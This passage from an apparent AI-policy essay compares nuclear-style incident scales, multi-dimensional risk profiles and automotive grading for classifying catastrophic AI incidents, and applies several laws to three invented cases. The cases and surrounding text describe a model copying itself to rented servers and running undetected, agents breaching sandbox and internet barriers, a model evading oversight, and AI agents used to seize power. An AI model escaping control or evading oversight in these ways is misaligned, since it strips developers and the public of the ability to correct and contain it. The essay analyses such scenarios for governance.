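2. How badly did the barriers inside the plant fail?
3. How much of the "defence in depth", the series of backup protections, stopped working?

Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7 because of the radiation they released. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody but rates 5, mainly because much of the reactor core melted. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. The fire rates 3, the highest level for the loss of safety defences alone.

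AI companies could use a similar scale for their defences. In the Hugging Face attack, the barriers between agents failed, the barrier to the internet failed, and OpenAI's monitoring took a week to identify the attackers. An inspector could rate those failures without deciding whether the agents might have caused $1 billion in damage.

This would be harder for AI than for a nuclear power station, because a nuclear licence specifies which protections must exist and engineers know roughly how much each one contributes. AI developers have no common list, so a company that lost its only barrier, a weak one, might score better than a careful company that lost two of its six. Capping near misses at level 3 might also suit reactors better than AI. If a model capable of killing millions escaped and stopped only because its rented servers ran out of credit, many people would want a higher rating than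 "serious incident".

Even the nuclear ratings can take time to settle. Japanese authorities first rated Fukushima a 4, then raised it to 5 a few days later and to 7 after a month. That delay is tolerable when the rating is meant to inform the public, but it would be a problem if a shutdown order depended on it.

### Profiles of several dimensions

A profile describes a risk by several characteristics without necessarily adding them up. Chin proposes seven:

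| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to cause harm |
| Competency | Whether the danger comes from what a model does well or from its failures |
| Entity | Whether it comes from people, AI or both |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting |
| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct path or spreads through feedback and chain reactions |
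| Reach | Whether it stays with those involved or spills over to others |
| Order | Whether the harm is an immediate effect or a consequence of an earlier one |

The list omits speed and reversibility, though both appear in work that Chin draws on. The EU's code of practice, for instance, has developers consider whether a risk could develop quickly, trigger other harms, or be difficult or impossible to reverse, and whether it is "asymmetric", meaning that a few people or events could set it off.

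Reversibility is probably the most useful measure to add to deaths and economic loss. The owners of $1.1 billion worth of burnt warehouses can rebuild them, but a population may never recover from a takeover by a regime that nobody can remove, even if the takeover caused no deaths or economic loss. A developer might be able to delete one escaped copy of a model, but not 10,000 copies on computers it can't find.

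Chin uses the profiles mainly to choose safeguards. If a danger is intentional, a company can check who its customers are. If it could spread through a chain of small failures, engineers need methods for studying the whole system, not just its parts. Choosing safeguards this way is sensible and doesn't require a threshold.

Profiles work less well as legal definitions. With three options for "entity" and two for each of the other dimensions, there are

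3 × 2^6 = 192

possible profiles, and no legislature will write a rule for each. Assessors would also disagree more. If two people agree on any one dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven only

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

of the time. One of Chin's own classifications is easy to dispute. It describes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the effects mostly stay with those directly involved. The passengers on the Tokyo subway had nothing to do with the attack, so another assessor would reasonably choose the opposite.

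Car makers have a way to turn a short profile into one grade. An international standard for vehicle electronics has them score a failure on severity from 1 to 3, on how often drivers are exposed to the situation from 1 to 4, and on how hard it is to control from 1 to 3. The standard's grades follow the sum: a total of 7 gives grade A, and 10 gives grade D, which demands the strictest engineering. Brakes that fail at motorway speed might score

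3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

If most drivers could still stop the car some other way, the last score would fall to 2 and the grade to C.

DeepMind's outside reviewers tried this approach on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's concern with severe harm implied a high severity score. Control was uncertain because a model might get around oversight. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which might cover a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers concluded that the case probably called for very rigorous evidence. They reached this conclusion without estimating deaths, but they had to guess what "internal deployment" covered, which DeepMind could easily have specified.

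### Three cases

The table applies each approach to three invented cases:

- **Cyberattack.** An unsupervised model wipes data and software worth $3 billion at several hundred companies in a day. Nobody gets hurt.
- **Escape.** A model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers and runs there for four days before the developer finds it. It injures nobody and damages nothing.
- **Seizure of power.** Over six years, an elected president replaces police, tax officials and election staff with AI agents that obey orders, then cancels the next election. Nobody dies.

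The rows for capability triggers, graded scales and profiles assume that somebody has adapted these approaches to AI.

| Approach | Cyberattack | Escape | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Covered, through the dollar test | No catastrophic harm, but perhaps evidence of a catastrophic risk | Not covered |
| SB 53's incident reports | Reportable once damage passes $1 billion | Not reportable, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk | Not reportable |
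| FRONTIER Act's incident reports | Reportable, perhaps earlier as a loss of control | Reportable as a loss of control | Not reportable, because the agents obey their user |
| EU definitions | A systemic risk and a serious incident | A systemic risk; reportable under the code of practice | Possibly a systemic risk, but the national security exemption may apply |
| Senate amendment | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered while the president controls the agents |
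| Capability triggers | Covered before the attack, if tests reveal the ability | Covered before the escape, if tests reveal the ability | Covered only if a threshold includes helping to seize power |
| British-style scale | 4 for economic cost, 0 for deaths | Close to 0 on every impact | High for security once elections end, but the slow build-up belongs to a separate assessment |
| Nuclear-style scale | High, for actual damage | Up to 3, for failed safeguards | Unclear, unless the scale treats courts and elections as safeguards |
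| Profile with speed and reversibility | Fast, widespread and partly reversible | Fast, and hard to reverse if copies spread | Slow, widespread and very hard to reverse |
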